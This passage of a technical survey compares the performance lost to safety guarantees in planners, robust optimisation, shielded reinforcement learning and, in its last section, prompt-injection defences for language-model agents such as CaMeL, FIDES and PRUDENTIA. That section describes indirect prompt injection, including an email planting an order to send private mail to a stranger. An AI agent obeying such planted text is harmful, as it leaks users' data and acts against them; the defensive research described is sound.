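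Yoon and colleagues' results on the 2006 problems are a reason not to read too much into the table. FF-Hindsight+ succeeded in 2,435 of 4,050 attempts, while the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in about 3,100, based on the earlier paper's percentages. The comparison is loose because the experiments took place years apart on different computers, but the simpler FF-Replan was also ahead in four of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues suspect that their planner sampled too few futures in some of these domains to tell good actions from bad.

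Schmalz points out in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that the fast replanners still cannot guarantee finding the best solution or reaching the goal.

### A planner that looks for strong-cyclic plans

Careful planning need not be slow. PRP, a planner by Muise and colleagues, ignores probabilities but looks for a strong-cyclic plan before it acts. Like FF-Replan, it uses a fast planner to find a plan that assumes convenient outcomes. It then plans for each inconvenient outcome and rules out actions that could lead to a dead end. It also records only the facts that matter to each decision, so one rule can cover many states.

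On three domains from the 2006 competition, PRP succeeded in every run, while the published figures for FF-Hindsight+ show success rates of 74% on the blocks, 65% on the elevators and 69% on air travel. PRP needed 8 seconds in total for the blocks problems, and FF-Hindsight+ needed 900. None of the three domains has dead ends, so FF-Hindsight+ failed by running out of time. The two planners ran on different set-ups, but hardware probably doesn't explain differences this large. PRP also solved a triangle tireworld problem about twice the size of the largest that FF-Hindsight+ had solved, in under 30 minutes.

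PRP and FF-Hindsight+ both succeeded 67% of the time on the river problem. A strong-cyclic plan would succeed every time, so PRP cannot have found one and instead returned the best policy it could.

Muise and colleagues also compared PRP with a version of itself that behaves like FF-Replan. The most striking gap was on a set of block-stacking problems, which PRP finished in 74 actions on average and the imitation in 17,593. Both always reached the goal. The gap arose because the problems included two facts that were irrelevant to the task and that every action changed at random. PRP ignored these facts, but the imitation treated each combination of them as a new state, made a separate choice in each, and sometimes went in circles. Strong-cyclic planning does not explain the gap, because PRP had no time to plan ahead in this test and replanned as it went, just as the imitation did.

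Without the irrelevant facts, PRP and the imitation were close. On larger block-stacking problems, PRP needed 75.8 actions and the imitation needed 77.4. In the forest domain, where an agent has to find its way past hazards, PRP needed 65.7 and the imitation needed 60.4. Those forest problems were all designed to have strong-cyclic plans. PRP proved that at least 48 of the 90 original forest problems had none, and online replanning failed consistently there.

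### Limiting how many things go wrong at once

Optimisation researchers have measured how much performance is lost to caution when someone must make a decision before knowing the exact data. The traditional worst-case method requires the decision to satisfy every constraint even if all the uncertain numbers take their worst values at once. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, protect a constraint against deviations in at most Γ of its *n* uncertain numbers. Setting Γ = 0 ignores the uncertainty, and Γ = *n* gives the full worst case.

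Take a constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, where x is the decision and each coefficient aⱼ may differ from its estimate āⱼ by up to âⱼ. The protected version is

Σ āⱼxⱼ + max over S of Σ âⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

where S is any set of at most Γ coefficients, and the second sum runs over S. The added term is a reserve that covers the Γ most damaging deviations.

The reserve also helps when more than Γ numbers deviate, because some errors cancel others. If the deviations are independent and each number is as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount, the constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n).

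The reason is easiest to see when every term can deviate by up to the same amount d. The actual deviations are then η₁d, …, ηₙd, with each η between −1 and 1. The reserve is Γd, so the constraint fails only if the η's add up to more than Γ. For any positive θ, the chance of that is at most e^(−θΓ) times the expected value of e^(θ(η₁ + … + ηₙ)). Because the η's are independent, this expected value is a product of *n* factors, and because they are symmetrically distributed around zero, each factor is at most e^(θ²/2). The chance of failure is therefore at most e^(−θΓ + nθ²/2), which is smallest at θ = Γ/n, where it equals e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

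With *n* = 100 and Γ = 30, the bound is e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%, so a reserve 30% as large as the full worst case requires is enough to make failure rare. Keeping the bound at 1% takes a Γ of about 3√n, which shrinks as a share of *n* as the number of uncertain quantities grows. With 10,000 quantities, the share is about 3%. With fewer than ten, the formula gives full protection, since there are too few errors to cancel.

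The paper's knapsack example involves choosing from 200 items to load under a weight limit of 4,000, when each weight may be up to 10% above or below its estimate. A plan that ignores the uncertainty is worth 5,592 but breaks the limit about half the time. Full protection reduces the value by 5.5%, to 5,283, while setting Γ to about 37 reduces it by only 1.5%. With that setting, the chance of breaking the limit is 3.4% by the formula above, or about 0.6% by a sharper estimate.

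The difference can be much larger when a safe alternative exists. Suppose an investor can split money equally among 100 shares, each expected to return 8%, plus or minus up to 20 percentage points. In the full worst case the shares lose 12%, so a worst-case investor keeps the money in cash at 1%. With Γ = 30, the protected return is 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2%, so the investor buys the shares and expects 8%. The probability of a return below 2% is at most 1.1%.

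That figure depends on the shares moving independently, but in a crash they fall together. If all 100 always moved together between their two extremes, the investor would lose 12% half the time. The reserve would not help because no errors would cancel.

### Whether errors can be undone

In the planning experiments, replanning usually outperformed careful planning when an agent could undo its errors and usually did worse when it could not. The contrast is clearest between the tyre problems with a rescue service and those without one.

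In the road map example, the careful driver's gain becomes a loss when flats do less harm, even if they are just as frequent. With every spare in place and the same values as before (100 for arriving by the short road, 95 by the long road), the careful driver gains 14 when one drive in ten ends in a flat. Now suppose the driver can call for rescue at B or C, which lowers the value of the trip by 20 each time. The short road has 0.2 flats on average, so it is worth 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 96, and the careful driver loses 1.

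The knapsack changes in the same way. Bertsimas and Sim's reserve matters because the loader cannot change the load after weighing it. If the loader could remove items, they would need to do so only when the load was too heavy. This would typically mean removing one or two of about 160 items, losing less than 1% of the value.

Caution helps against a permanent error only if the error is likely enough, the agent can avoid it, and the careful planner finishes its calculation. If flats are rare enough, the careful driver loses by taking the long road even when no rescue is available. The power-plant operator had no way to avoid the error, and the 2004 entrants failed to finish their calculations on the exploding blocks. When any of these conditions is not met, a benchmark may not show an advantage for careful planning, so FF-Replan's good results in domains with dead ends do not show that dead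 ends are harmless.

### Comparisons still missing

Nobody seems to have run a planner that maximises the chance of success, a replanner, and planners for strong and strong-cyclic plans on the same problems with the same computer and time limit. Calderon Jaramillo and colleagues found no strong plans for the 2008 competition problems, so those problems could not be used to measure how much performance a strong plan gives up.

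The competitions also averaged the number of actions over successful attempts only, so failures did not affect the average. In the 2006 tyre domain, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan averaged 2.7 actions and another planner, FOALP, averaged 5.1, with success rates of about 82% each. A planner that strands the car after every flat tyre can look quick because the average excludes the stranded trips. A fairer test would add a stated penalty for each failure and report results for several penalties.

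A more informative experiment would keep one problem fixed and gradually raise the chance of an irreversible failure, to find the point at which careful planning starts to win. Yoon and colleagues did something similar with a robot that has to carry ten balls, varying how many were slippery. As the number of slippery balls rose from none to all ten, the planning time of FF-Hindsight+ rose from almost nothing to six minutes, while the older FF-Hindsight took 14 minutes throughout. But the robot can pick up a ball it drops, so the experiment measured only planning time.

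In all these tests, each program ran alone in a simulator. No test had a careful agent compete with a less careful one for the same prize, where finishing second might be worth nothing.

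## Performance gaps measured in safe reinforcement learning

The planners in those contests began with a complete description of the problem, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more. An agent that learns what is dangerous by trying it will do dangerous things, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to restrict it, both during and after training. Their experiments compare the rewards of restricted and unrestricted agents, but the difference does not measure how much reward an agent must give up for a safety guarantee, because training may have gone badly for either agent.

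### What an agent can learn from samples

Suppose a policy fails on a proportion *p* of trials, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. More trials lower the bound, but it never reaches zero, so an agent that only samples its environment can't certify that a policy never fails. The bound also assumes a fixed policy. An agent in training keeps changing its policy, so its early successes are weak evidence about its current behaviour.

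Agents that learn by sampling also break safety rules. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents on six small grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps without knowing exactly where they were. Without protection, agents using REINFORCE, a standard learning method, broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, or attempts at the task, averaged over the six tasks. After training they still broke the rule 1,023 times.

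A worst-case guarantee therefore needs knowledge that the agent did not get by sampling. Carr and colleagues show that to guarantee an agent avoids bad states and can still reach its goal, a designer must know exactly which outcomes each action can have in each state, but not their probabilities. A planner uses the same information to find a strong-cyclic plan. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the designer's list of outcomes may include some that never happen, since these can only make the agent more careful. If the agent must also reach a goal, these extra outcomes can do harm, because the program may rely on one of them to get there. If the list omits a real outcome, neither guarantee holds in general.

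### Shields

A shield uses such a model to block a learning agent's actions that break a safety requirement. An absolute shield allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves the agent with a policy that is certain to avoid failure. On the road map that has no spare at F and lets the driver stay put, this shield blocks the drives from A to B and from E to F, which Schmalz and Jain would call faults, so the driver never arrives.

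Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a looser rule that uses probabilities. Their program first computes the risk of each action, meaning the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it. If r* is the lowest risk of any action in the current state, the "δ-shield" allows action *a* when

δ × risk(a) ≤ r*

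The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. Suppose three actions carry risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, which here means the first two. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available.

A fixed threshold, by contrast, can block every action. A 1% risk limit, for example, would block all three actions here. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) use fixed thresholds in some experiments and let the agent take the safest action whenever the threshold would block them all.

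If some action carries no risk, r* is zero, and under the relative rule any δ above zero blocks every action with any risk, however small. At E the driver can stay put without risk, so a δ-shield forbids the drive to F whether the chance of a flat is one in ten or one in a billion. But where the safest action has a 30% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows an action with a 60% risk.

Unlike a mission-wide chance constraint, a δ-shield also does not limit total risk. It rates each action as if the agent will make the safest choices from then on, but the agent can take another slightly risky action at every later step. Jansen and colleagues consider rating actions as if the agent will make the worst choices later. This would give a guarantee, but they point out that it could restrict the agent too much and might again leave it with no allowed action.

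### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on Pac-Man. The agent gains 10 points for each dot it eats and 500 for clearing the maze, and it loses 1 for each step and 500 if a ghost catches it. In a second task, a forklift collects packages in a warehouse whose corridors may be too narrow for two forklifts to pass. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

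| Task | Score without a shield | Score with a shield | Success rate without | Success rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| Pac-Man, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| Pac-Man, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| Pac-Man, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |
| Warehouse, shield at eight crossings | −186 | 420 | 16% | 71% |

With four ghosts, the shield raised Pac-Man's score, but Pac-Man won no games. The shield often saved Pac-Man from an immediate threat, but its ten-step horizon was too short to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding him. In the warehouse, protecting only the two crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate to 31%, and protecting more than eight crossings added very little.

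These experiments compare a δ-shield with no shield. They show that shielding can help an agent learn, but they don't include an absolute shield, so they don't measure how much performance an agent loses when safety must be certain. Because a guarantee can never raise the best achievable performance, the gains must come from training. Three hundred games were too few for the unshielded agent to learn how to stay alive.

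A made-up example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose the best policy for a task earns 100 and the best safe policy earns 95, so the price of the guarantee is 5. After a short training run, the unrestricted agent earns 60 and the safe agent earns 90. Then

measured loss = price + safe agent's shortfall − unrestricted agent's shortfall = 5 + 5 − 40 = −30

The guarantee seems to be worth 30 points, although it has a price of 5.

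Carr and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how large these shortfalls can be. In a task called Avoid, the agent has to cross a grid without meeting patrolling robots. The best policy earns about 991. The unshielded agent earned −100 because it learned to sit in a corner that the robots never visit. It was as timid as the frozen robot in the crowded room, although no safety guarantee required this. When the agents could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the optimal policy on all six tasks, even without a shield. Learning with full information is easier, but the result suggests that the unshielded agents' poor scores were due in large part to the difficulty of learning.

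Shields help here because they change what the agent experiences. In the maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With an absolute shield, it reached the exit after about 47 random steps, so it discovered the reward much sooner than it did without one.

The Pac-Man shield still depends on samples because its model is estimated from them. Jansen and colleagues watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often they made each move in each kind of situation. A move that a ghost never made gets a probability of zero, and the shield treats it as impossible. If they had watched 300 decisions in one kind of situation without seeing a certain move, the ghost could still make that move up to 1% of the time.

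### Tasks in which a shield lowers the score

The clearest performance loss is in Carr and colleagues' refuelling task, where a rover has to cross a six-by-six grid with an obstacle on the diagonal. Each move uses energy and has an uncertain result. The battery holds eight units, and the rover can recharge only at certain stations. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it could stray too far from a station. Crossing the grid takes some luck with the moves, so a shielded rover may need several attempts.

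When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached its goal, while the unshielded one risked running out of battery and got there in under 13 steps in many runs. The gap faded as episodes got longer, because the shielded rover had time to wait for a lucky sequence of moves. Carr and colleagues prove that a shielded agent eventually reaches its goal if it keeps trying every allowed action. The proof sets no limit on the number of steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet a deadline.

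Of all these results, this one probably comes closest to measuring the performance lost to the safety requirement itself, because the requirement forbids the gamble that succeeds and better training would not change that. The measurement still isn't exact, since both rovers followed learned policies and, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge, a shield can be stricter than it needs to be.

The loss can also be close to zero. In Evade, another of their tasks, an agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield made little difference to the score because it usually had nothing to block, and when it did block a move, an equally good one was often available. The blocked moves would seldom have led to a collision anyway.

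Könighofer and colleagues studied a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to cut the other off. With a simple learning agent, the shielded version won 96 of 100 games after training, compared with 54 for the unshielded one.

They then trained a more sophisticated agent with two fixed thresholds. The strict shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the permissive one allowed risks of up to 50%. The agent earned slightly less with the strict shield because it stayed away from apples whenever there was a small chance of a crash, which gave the rival time to finish its own. Any shield was better than none during training, but beyond some point extra caution helped the rival. The researchers measured this small effect while the agents were still learning, so it is suggestive rather than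 precise.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, studied systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. Their examples include a car that follows another as closely as possible, a voltage converter, an oil pump, and a ball that a player must hit to keep bouncing. They trained unshielded agents with failure penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. Agents with low penalties performed the tasks most efficiently of all but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made failures rarer but did not eliminate them.

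The low costs are partly due to how the agents were scored. Brorholt and colleagues applied the penalty for failure during training but left it out of the final scores. In the ball task, each hit adds 1 to the cost, so an agent with no penalty does best by never hitting the ball and letting it come to rest. That policy has zero cost, which makes the shield's cost look high by comparison. As with the driver who calls for rescue, the size of the gap depends on how heavily failure is penalized.

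### Losses that better training would remove

Brorholt and colleagues also isolated one kind of training failure almost completely, by giving some agents a shield from the start of training and others the same shield only after training. On the car-following task, the agents trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for those that received it afterwards. Both groups obeyed the same safety rules, so the guarantee restricted them equally, and the 39% lower average cost comes entirely from the way the agents learned.

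An agent that trains without a shield may learn a strategy that relies on unsafe moves. When the shield later blocks one of them, the agent ends up in situations its strategy did not prepare it for. Brorholt and colleagues chose the replacement action to minimise cost, but this reduced cost by only 5% and made the shield intervene 29% more often.

Computing the shield can also cause a loss, which is the third source of conservatism described earlier. For the ball task, Brorholt and colleagues used a program that calculates every state the ball might reach. With a time step of 0.002, it ran for more than 24 hours and classified the starting state as unsafe. With a step of 0.001, it took 41 hours and produced a working shield. The ball was the same in both runs, so a safe policy existed even though the first run did not find one.

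Their own method takes 19 minutes because it simulates a sample of starting points instead. A sample can miss a dangerous outcome, and with the fewest sample points one of their shields did let the ball die. When they used more points, a random agent behind the shield ran for a million episodes on each of several problems without a failure. For the car, the converter and the pump, this establishes with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of episodes are safe, which still allows up to five failures per million.

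Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that the usual kind of shield can keep an agent from learning the best safe policy, even if the shield's information about safety is perfect. The shield rejects unsafe actions until the agent proposes a safe one. Many learning methods then update the agent's policy as if it had chosen the final action without the shield. But the action came from the agent's policy combined with the shield, so the update is computed for the wrong policy.

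Yang and colleagues make the shield part of the policy that the agent updates. If π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose action *a*, the new probability is

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) / P(safe)

where P(safe) is the agent's overall chance of acting safely. Suppose a car's sensors report an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If the agent would accelerate half the time and otherwise brake, which is always safe, its overall chance of acting safely is 64%. The formula cuts the probability of accelerating from 50% to about 22% and raises the overall chance to 84%. Yang and colleagues prove that learning in this way converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect. With noisy sensors, as here, the car still accelerates sometimes, so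 the method reduces the danger without giving a worst-case guarantee.

An agent that has always had a shield may also be poorly prepared to play without one. Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of an aggressive snake, which earned extra reward for winning and tended to win by cutting off its rival. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a 1% shield. "Told of blocked moves" means the agent lost points whenever the shield blocked a move.

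| How the snake trained | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| 1% shield | 698 | 906 |
| 1% shield, told of blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| 50% shield, told of blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the snake that had trained unprotected won most often, because it had crashed many times and learned to avoid crashing. With a shield, all four snakes performed about equally well. The first row also isolates the shield's effect, since the same trained snake played with and without it, and won 43 more games with it.

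Carr and colleagues got a more encouraging result by leaving the shield on for 1,000 episodes and then applying it less and less often. The agents broke the safety rule only 27 times during training and 5 times afterwards. Switching the shield off all at once led to 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards, still far fewer than for agents that never had a shield. These agents may have done better than the snakes because they kept learning after the shield was gone, while the snakes' policy was fixed. In either case, removing the shield also removes its guarantee.

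### A budget for risk

A δ-shield judges each decision separately, so it can be too strict in one state and too lenient in the next. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead limits the agent's total probability of failure to the highest level the designer will accept. It assumes the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards.

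Each state comes with a budget *q*, and the agent starts with *q* = *p*. With every action, the agent also decides how much budget it will have in each possible next state. Two rules restrict the division:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed *q*.
- No state may receive less than the lowest risk of failure achievable from it. For a state in which the agent has already failed, this is 1.

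These rules keep the total risk within *p* because the average budget starts at *p* and can never rise. If the agent has failed with probability *f* by some point, the failed runs alone contribute *f* × 1 to the average, so *f* can't be more than *p*.

Suppose the road map has no spare at F, each drive has a 10% chance of a flat, and the budget is 10%. The driver reaches E with the whole budget left. The drive to F requires a budget of 100% if the tyre goes flat and 0% if it doesn't, which averages exactly 10%, so the budget shield allows it. A δ-shield would block the same drive for any δ above zero. The budget shield blocks the short road at A because that road requires a budget of 19%.

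If the budget is only 5%, a driver who cannot randomize must stop at E. The budget shield lets the driver toss a coin there and drive on only if it lands heads, so the driver fails on 5% of trips and arrives on 45%. Whoever set the limit may still object, because every trip that continues past E has a 10% risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy this shield allows is as good as the best policy within the risk limit, so the only necessary loss comes from the limit itself. If the program has only upper estimates of those risks, the loss from using the shield shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit. Training may still not find the best policy, and it can be slower because the agent has to learn how to divide its risk budget as well as how to act.

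The experiments tested the idea on six small tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%, using PPO, a popular learning algorithm. The comparison agents were an unshielded PPO agent and two others that learn to respect a constraint without a shield. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for breaking the constraint, and CPO limits how far each update can change the policy.

In four of the tasks, the agent earns 1 for reaching a target on a grid while avoiding bombs or lava. The shielded agent's average reward was 1 or almost 1, the most any policy can earn, so guaranteeing safety reduced the achievable reward by close to zero in these tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the constraint but did not maximise the reward on any task. On the grids, nearly all of their shortfall therefore came from failures in training. The researchers suggest that such methods converge slowly when the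 safety requirement is very restrictive.

The shielded agent needed more time than unshielded PPO, especially in two tasks with a bridge over lava. An agent that ignores safety can walk straight ahead, while a safe one has to find the bridge or a way around.

The safety rule lowers the reward an agent can earn in the streaming media task. A buffer loses a packet with probability 0.7 at each step. The agent can refill it fast, adding a packet with probability 0.9, or slowly, with probability 0.1, and it loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. The rule allows fast refilling on at most half of the 40 steps. At that limit the buffer gains 0.5 packets per step on average, less than the 0.7 it loses, so it tends to run down. If the agent could always refill fast, the buffer would gain more than it lost. The shielded agent improved with training, but its average reward stayed below zero, and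 the rule must account for part of that loss however well the agent learns.

### Safety without a model

Later in 2025, *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduced a shield that needs no model of the environment. It still uses a budget, but the budget limits average cost instead of the probability of failure. The agent learns to estimate the lowest future cost of each action, and the shield uses these estimates to adjust the agent's choices.

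Without a model, the guarantee is only as good as the estimates. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the average total cost satisfies

cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With a budget of 10, γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 0.1, the bound is 10 + 0.2/0.01 = 30, three times the budget. The agent doesn't know Δ during training either. ProSh therefore does not escape the limits of sampling, and its promise concerns an average, which allows individual runs to go well over the budget. The proof that the shield preserves the best policy also covers only environments without chance.

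The team tested ProSh on six tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots. In some, a robot has to move fast without breaking a speed limit. In others, it has to circle inside a boundary or reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The team compared ProSh with methods including CPO, a similar method called FOCOPS, and PPO-Saute, which tracks how much of its budget each run has left. They trained each agent three times.

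| Task | Cost limit | ProSh | PPO-Saute | CPO and FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (speed limit) | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Lower reward than ProSh | Over the limit, with lower reward than ProSh |
| Hopper (speed limit) | 10 | Within the limit throughout | Within the limit, with the highest reward | Over the limit, with similar reward to ProSh |
| Point Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a few steps | Within the limit, with lower reward | Over the limit, with similar reward |
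| Car Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a few steps | Within the limit, with lower reward | Over the limit, with very slightly higher reward |
| Point Goal | 5 | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Within the limit, with very little reward | Over the limit, with higher reward |
| Car Goal | 5 | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Within the limit, with very little reward | Over the limit, with slightly higher reward |

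No agent in this comparison ignored the cost limit, so the results can't show how much reward is lost by obeying it. Keeping the average cost at 5 doesn't explain PPO-Saute's tiny reward on Car Goal, since ProSh earned much more while staying close to that limit. PPO-Saute may have earned less because it meets a stricter requirement, holding each run to the budget, or it may just have learned badly.

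The Point Goal results are harder to interpret. CPO and FOCOPS earned more than ProSh but broke the limit, so their extra reward could come from the violations or from better learning. The streaming task would be a good place to separate the two, because with only 462 states and 40 steps, the best possible reward can be calculated both with and without the rule. The gap between each trained agent's reward and the relevant optimum would then be the reward lost to imperfect training.

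## What guarantees cost language-model agents

The shields and planners described so far guard against chance, or against opponents whose possible moves the designer can list. Agents built on language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, face opponents who can write anything. Such an agent takes a request in plain language and calls tools, for example to send email or fetch a web page, until it judges the task finished. The model reads the text these tools return in much the same way as it reads the user's request, so anyone who can place text where the agent will find it can try to give the agent orders. This is called indirect prompt injection. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one of the emails tells the agent to send private mail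 to a stranger.

One defence is to train a program to recognise attacks, but it will miss some, and an attacker can search for the rare text that gets through. Another is to restrict the agent by design so that no text can lead to a forbidden action.

Most measurements of how much these defences reduce an agent's useful work use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Researchers run the tasks without an attack and compare how many the agent completes with and without the defence.

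### Writing the plan before reading anything

The best-known defence by design is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting starts at three.

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the channel's messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
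2. An interpreter runs the program. The privileged model never sees the chat messages.
3. When the program needs the address, a second, "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns one. This model cannot call any tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, listing where it came from and who may read it. The address came from messages that other people wrote, so it counts as untrusted.
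5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, a few lines of ordinary code that check the arguments and their records. If the policy accepts only trusted recipients, the interpreter refuses to send the message.

A planted instruction in the channel cannot add a step to the program, because the program already exists when the system reads the channel. But it can change the address that the quarantined model returns, so step 5 is necessary.

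CaMeL would refuse in step 5 even if the address really were Bob's, because its check depends on where a value came from and can't distinguish true values from false ones when the source is untrusted. In the price formula, CaMeL restricts the allowed policies to those that choose their actions without looking at untrusted text, and the price is how much better the agent could have done by using that text.

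On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to the revised version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper. Nikolaou and colleagues got a much lower result with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with which CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, or 51%. In another 22, the program ran but did not do what the user wanted, a failure that better models would probably fix. The policies seem to have stopped the other 26, although nobody was attacking. A better model could complete some of those by finding a different program that the policies accept, but not a task whose only solution breaks a policy. The test had no undefended agent for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 97 tasks the same model would have solved without CaMeL.

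### Labelling what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a less rigid system called FIDES, whose planner works one step at a time and can change course. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted too. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable that the planner can pass to other tools without seeing the contents.

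The planner may also read the hidden text, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policies block most consequential actions, such as payments. The planner can avoid this by having a quarantined model summarise the text, then passing the summary along without reading it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared it with a plain agent that hides nothing, both with and without policies that block unsafe actions. The second column of the table gives their estimate of how many tasks are "data-dependent", meaning the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

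| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Plain agent, no policies | Plain agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 25% | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Policies halve the plain agent's average because it reads everything, including untrusted text, and the policies then block tools it needs. The exception is travel, where many tasks need only tools that the policies still allow. There, the plain agent loses nothing and does better than FIDES, even without hiding untrusted text.

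Most of the gap between 84% and 50% comes from GPT-4o's trouble working with hidden text. With the policies switched off, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks, so hidden text accounts for some 24 points of the loss and blocked actions for only about 10. The paper's introduction puts the loss from hidden text at 6.3%, but its own results table does not support that figure. GPT-4o mixed up variable names, for example, or called unnecessary tools and made its context untrusted for no reason. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

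We can also use the table to estimate how much the guarantee itself reduces task completion, leaving out the model's mistakes. The percentages in the second column amount to 20 of the 97 tasks. Costa and colleagues say that an ideal planner could complete the other 77 (79%) under their policies. Without policies, an ideal planner could complete all 97. The guarantee therefore lowers the best possible completion rate on this benchmark by at most 21 percentage points, and by less if some data-dependent tasks need no forbidden action.

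PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES, gets closer to that limit. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, observe that earlier planners didn't know the rules they had to follow and ran into them by accident. PRUDENTIA receives the policies and the labels, and has to explain why it needs hidden text before revealing it. It can also ask the user to vouch for a text once, so if a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user can approve the email instead of ten separate actions.

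Kolluri and colleagues also object to how researchers had measured how much guarantees reduce an agent's performance. Earlier comparisons required agents with guarantees to finish tasks without any help, but let undefended agents take every consequential action as if a person had approved it. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted how many tasks each agent completed with a given number of approvals. The figures below are for GPT-5.

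| Agent | No approvals | Unlimited approvals | Approvals used, all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA did as well as the plain agent did with unlimited approvals, but the two agents plan differently, so this doesn't show that the guarantee leaves performance unchanged. A fairer comparison is between PRUDENTIA with and without approvals. Its completion rate was 7.3 points higher when it could ask a person to allow actions the policies forbade.

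The gain depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3%. PRUDENTIA with GPT-4o also cost about four to ten times as much as a plain agent with the same policies, though still only four to six US cents per task.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo may make these designs look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. This criterion is narrower than the one that gave 20 data-dependent tasks. For example, an agent asked to pay the bill in a certain file can plan both steps, reading the file and making the payment, before it starts. Outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains instructions that the agent ought to follow, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction in that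 text.

Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

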